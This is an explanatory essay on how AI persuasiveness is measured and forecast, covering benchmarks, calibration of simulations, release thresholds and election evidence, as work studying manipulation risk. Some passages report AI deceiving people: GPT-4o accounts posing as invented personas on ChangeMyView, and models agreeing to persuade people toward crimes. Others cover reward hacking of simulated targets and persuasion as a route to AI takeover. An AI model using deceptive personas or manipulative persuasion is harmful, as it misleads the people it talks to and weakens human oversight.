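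### How developers test persuasion

Developers test persuasion in several ways, and only some of these tests measure whether people changed their minds. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a threshold for harmful manipulation in its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy it uses to track dangerous abilities in its models. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company based its tests of Gemini 3 Pro on studies that separately measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and how its conversations affected people's attitudes and behaviour.

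In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind wrote that "research into harmful manipulation from a severe risk perspective is nascent" and called both the threshold and its own assessment exploratory. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety report on a newer model, includes a capability assessment for harmful manipulation and testing by outside organisations.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, describes an OpenAI test in which GPT-4o and other models wrote arguments like those on ChangeMyView and contractors rated the arguments' quality. GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Anthropic's 2024 test, by contrast, measured how far people's attitudes changed.

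Both tests used models that are now old. Linch thinks AI's ability to persuade is much less well understood than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity, and that "it is surprisingly difficult to know" how persuasive the latest systems are.

Other tests measure whether a system will try to persuade people at all. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that leading models refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many of them complied when asked to persuade someone else to commit it. Forecasters need to know whether a system will try, because one that refuses, or argues the other side as GPT-5.2 did with conspiracy theories, will not have the predicted effect. Knowing that a system will try is not enough to predict how far it will move people, which might be 1 point or 20.

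Some researchers use no human participants. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) surveys AI agents before and after a simulated group discussion. For the second survey, each agent receives the transcript and its earlier answers, and is told to "update your ratings and rankings below based on the deliberation". This method may be fine for studying how models deliberate, but it would probably overestimate how much people change their attitudes, since researchers don't tell participants in ordinary experiments to update their answers.

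### A benchmark built on real opinion change

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares AI's influence on real people with that of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens give their views, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and give their views again. The researchers regard this as a legitimate way for people to change their minds. If an AI system shifts opinion in the same direction, they treat that as some evidence that its influence is benign.

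The study used 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, climate, voting rules and chatbots. Each of 4,088 Americans talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three-quarters discussed some of the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The models acted as discussion partners and were not instructed to change anyone's mind.

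About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on the general political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. These averages ignore direction, so they include careless and random movement. The average signed shifts were associated with those in the polls, but the travel group showed no such association.

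The polls had brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together, but the AI conversations left the gap about the same. Opinions became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though the increase was not clearly different from the travel group's.

The benchmark avoids the errors of simulated targets because both sides of its comparison use real people. But it tests the direction of influence more than its size. If a new system doubled every shift in opinion, its correlation with the polls would stay the same, so a dangerously persuasive system could score well. A developer would need a separate limit on how far the system moves people.

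Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences between the six models' effects, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply a correction fitted to one model to another. But the test could easily have missed moderate differences, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 1.5 points out of 10, two models' average shifts on a proposal would have to differ by about 0.6 points, or 6 points on a 100-point scale, to be statistically distinguishable. Models also seem to differ more when told to persuade, as they did in the conspiracy experiments.

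### New ways of persuading

A new system may persuade people in ways that the calibration experiments did not include. Linch describes a covert experiment in which researchers in Zurich used GPT-4o to run accounts on ChangeMyView. Their personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds, compared with the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test of the same model.

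The gap is about 1.3 standard deviations on a bell curve. The lies may explain some of it, but so may the difference in what was measured, because OpenAI's contractors rated arguments and the Zurich researchers looked at whether forum users changed their minds. Either way, the data for a simulation calibrated on honest arguments about public policy would not include a persuader that invents a life story.

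A system could also find new ways to persuade people honestly. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that benefits both that person and the persuader, then show the person true evidence. Binder expects sufficiently intelligent AI to be far better at this than people, but doesn't test the idea experimentally. Most persuasion experiments can't measure how well an AI chooses what to propose, because they give it a fixed position to defend.

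### An example with a safety limit

In this invented example, a developer will not release any system that shifts people's views by more than 5 points on a 100-point scale in one conversation. A simulation predicts that a new system will shift them by 6 points. In past experiments the calibration slope was 0.5, with a constant of zero, so the corrected forecast is 3 points and the system could be released. But the new system may persuade differently, so its slope could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.2.

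| Slope for the new system | Corrected forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 points | Passes |
| 0.5 | 3.0 points | Passes |
| 0.83 | 5.0 points | At the limit |
| 1.2 | 7.2 points | Fails |

The range of 1.8 to 7.2 points includes values on both sides of the limit, so the simulation can't show whether the system would exceed it. Simulating more people would make the original estimate of 6 points more precise but wouldn't narrow the range of slopes. If every slope in the range is equally likely, the system has a 41% chance of exceeding the limit.

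A trial with people could narrow the range if it is large enough to distinguish an effect of 3 points from one of 5. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, estimating the effect to within 2 points takes about 1,200 people in each group. A researcher who relied on the simulated effect of 6 points might recruit only 270 per group, which is enough to detect an effect of that size. The margin of error would then be about 4 points, so if the estimate were 3, the developer could not tell whether the true effect was above or below the limit.

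### The cost of each error

An underestimate can lead a developer to release a harmful system. The developer may not find out afterwards, because nobody routinely measures users' attitudes before and after they talk to a chatbot. An overestimate causes a false alarm, which can delay a harmless system and waste money and participants on an unnecessary trial. Frequent false alarms may also lead people to ignore the warnings.

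The developer's decision depends on how these costs compare. Let p be the probability that the system exceeds the limit, M the cost of releasing it if it does, and F the cost of holding it back if it doesn't. If the only choices are to release it or hold it back, holding it back is better when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed harm and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should hold the system back only if p, the chance that it exceeds the limit, is above 50%. A system with a 41% chance would therefore go ahead. If a missed harm is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off falls to 9% and the developer should clearly hold the same system back.

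Developers can usually run a human trial instead of relying on a simulation. At an assumed £5 per person, a trial with 2,400 participants would cost £12,000, which is very little for a large developer. Simulations are therefore most useful when there are too many versions of a system to test on people, and least useful as the only evidence for a release.

For some topics, though, a realistic trial would be unethical. Researchers can't, for example, assign people to a chatbot that recruits for a terrorist group and count how many join. For the same reason, few human results exist for calibrating a simulation on these topics.

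In most studies, simulated people have changed their minds more than real people did, an error that would mainly produce false alarms. But there are too many exceptions for a developer to treat a simulated effect as an upper limit.

### When a ranking is enough

A correct ranking is enough for choosing which systems to test. If a developer has 20 versions and can run human trials on only three, the top three in a correctly ranked simulation will include the most persuasive version, even if every predicted effect is twice the true size.

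A ranking can also sometimes show whether a new system exceeds a limit, if it includes systems already tested on people. Suppose the limit is 5 points, and system A moved people by 4 points and B by 8. A new system that correctly ranks below A must be under the limit, and one that correctly ranks above B must be over it. If it ranks between them, the developer still needs to know the size of its effect.

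However, the ranking of persuaders has to be right, and Moore and colleagues found that it depended on the simulated target. Bare repetition beat all five leading models against the target whose instructions included extra information about related beliefs. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much less persuasive against the explicit belief network than against the two targets that used only prompting.

This problem remains even though GPT-4 has ranked survey experiments well, because an evaluator comparing AI persuaders has to distinguish systems that may all make similar arguments.

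### Learning to persuade the simulation

Picking the system with the highest simulated effect tends to select one whose effect the simulation overestimates. Suppose that 100 versions of a chatbot have true effects averaging 4 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the simulation's errors have a standard deviation of 3. On average, the version with the highest simulated effect will have a simulated effect of about 12 points but a true effect of only 4.8. The most persuasive version would have a true effect of about 6.5 points.

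Training a system against a simulated target can make this worse, because training keeps shifting its messages towards whatever raises the simulated rating. Moore and colleagues liken the danger to reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing the intended task. Because repetition swayed their plain target so easily, a persuader trained against it could learn to repeat itself, which would look extremely persuasive in the simulation but might only annoy people.

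The opposite case, in which a developer trains a chatbot until it no longer changes a simulated target's views, matters more for safety. The developer might do this to make the chatbot less manipulative. But if the simulated target hardly responds to emotional appeals, the training would do little to remove them, and the chatbot could still use them on people. The simulation would also no longer be a useful check, because the chatbot was trained to pass it. The developer would need a test that was not used in training, preferably with people.

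A more lifelike simulation would still be dangerous, because someone could use it to train a more effective manipulator. Moore and colleagues recommend safeguards for any such training, such as human oversight and restrictions on the persuader's strategies. They leave it to future work to find out whether persuaders that do well against simulations also do well with people.

Hewitt and colleagues also warn against training a model to match their benchmark. A chatbot could shift opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll but by different means. It might also have better information than the poll's participants, and training it to agree with them would then make it worse.

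### From one conversation to the public

To forecast an effect on the public, the evaluator has to combine the effect of a conversation with several other quantities:

average shift = share of people reached × shift per person reached × share of the shift that lasts − shift caused by the other side

The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues gives an idea of how much these quantities matter. Its hidden arguments about universal basic income had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from one open argument. Being assigned the chatbot with the hidden arguments raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If those conversations had worked as well as the open argument, the average effect would have been 0.18, more than five times the actual effect.

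So limited reach cut the effect roughly in half, and weaker persuasion of the people reached cut it by another factor of five. The arguments were brief, and some of their effect had probably faded by the final survey. Among people who had a natural opening for the topic within a day of that survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, about twice the estimate for everyone reached. But these people may have been easier to persuade for other reasons.

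The chatbot would probably reach a much smaller share of people in ordinary use, because Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a topic with many natural openings. Even so, after five weeks the chatbot had brought up basic income with only a third of the group it was meant to persuade. The researchers then added economic news stories and suggested conversation topics to the platform, which raised the share to 60%, but basic income still came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

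A chatbot would have even fewer chances to influence people on some subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and only one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for 5.75%, so a chatbot that generally steered people towards the left or right would have more chances than one that promoted a single policy.

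The experiment found no sign that repetition makes up for weak messages. People whose earlier conversations suggested many openings for basic income later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for those with few openings, but were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence, because the margin of error was larger than the average effect and two conversations in eight weeks is not much repetition.

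More forceful persuasion could drive users away. People whose chatbot slipped in arguments were slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or continue using it, by 0.11 standard deviations each, though they did not send detectably fewer messages.

Experiments also usually test persuasion from only one side. If two opposing campaigns have equally persuasive chatbots and reach equally many people, the average shift is zero, even if a forecast of 10 points per conversation is right for both. A company that controls a popular chatbot would have an advantage, because its opponents may not be able to reach the same users. But Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could detect such a company's campaign by checking whether the chatbot's answers to the same questions had changed.

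### Why has nobody seen it?

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts that AI can persuade people in experiments but thinks that getting their attention is harder. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A campaign could therefore persuade between a third more and twice as many voters for the same money. This advantage is much smaller than the near-zero cost of a chatbot's messages might suggest.

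Simon also says that changing an existing view is harder still. The experiments give some reason to doubt this, because the AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested on political issues had larger effects on people who initially disagreed. However, those people had agreed to take part and listen.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasion seen in laboratory studies has not carried over into public life. The essay, published in November, cites the American midterm elections, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending, yet they lost heavily, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. A few campaigns also had chatbots text voters. In one, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

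The texting figures support the argument about attention. Suppose a chatbot moves everyone who replies by 10 points, about as far as in the political experiments. With a reply rate of 1.7%, the average shift among all targeted voters is 0.17 points. If the chatbot moves only those who stay engaged for an hour, the average is at most about 0.03 points.

Nobody could see a shift that small in an election result or a poll. So the lack of a visible swing is good evidence against mass persuasion in 2026, but it can't show whether the experiments exaggerate what happens once people start talking. The advertisements are even weaker evidence on that point, because they were one-way messages and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without them.

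Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. But the report covers early models and only the operations OpenAI caught. The Zurich accounts on ChangeMyView suggest that covert AI persuasion can work on a forum where people come to argue.

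Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and puts AI's current persuasive ability somewhere between an ordinary person's and an ordinary professional's. One reason for discounting the experiments is that the donations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were fractions of a pound. But Linch also thinks experiments may not bring out everything the models can do.

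The case for worrying is mostly about future systems. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argues that AI could soon become more persuasive than any human, and that many of the most likely early routes to an AI takeover depend on that ability. The essay shows a limit of Tadepalli's and Simon's arguments, though it isn't a direct reply to them. A system that needs help from one official or engineer doesn't have to reach millions of voters, so a forecast of that risk depends far more on how a conversation affects one particular person than on the average shift in the public.

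Velez and colleagues note that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election, and that chatbots will have more chances to persuade as people rely on them more. When they treated one of their questions as a vote, the eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, with a 95% range from −1.6 to 3.7.
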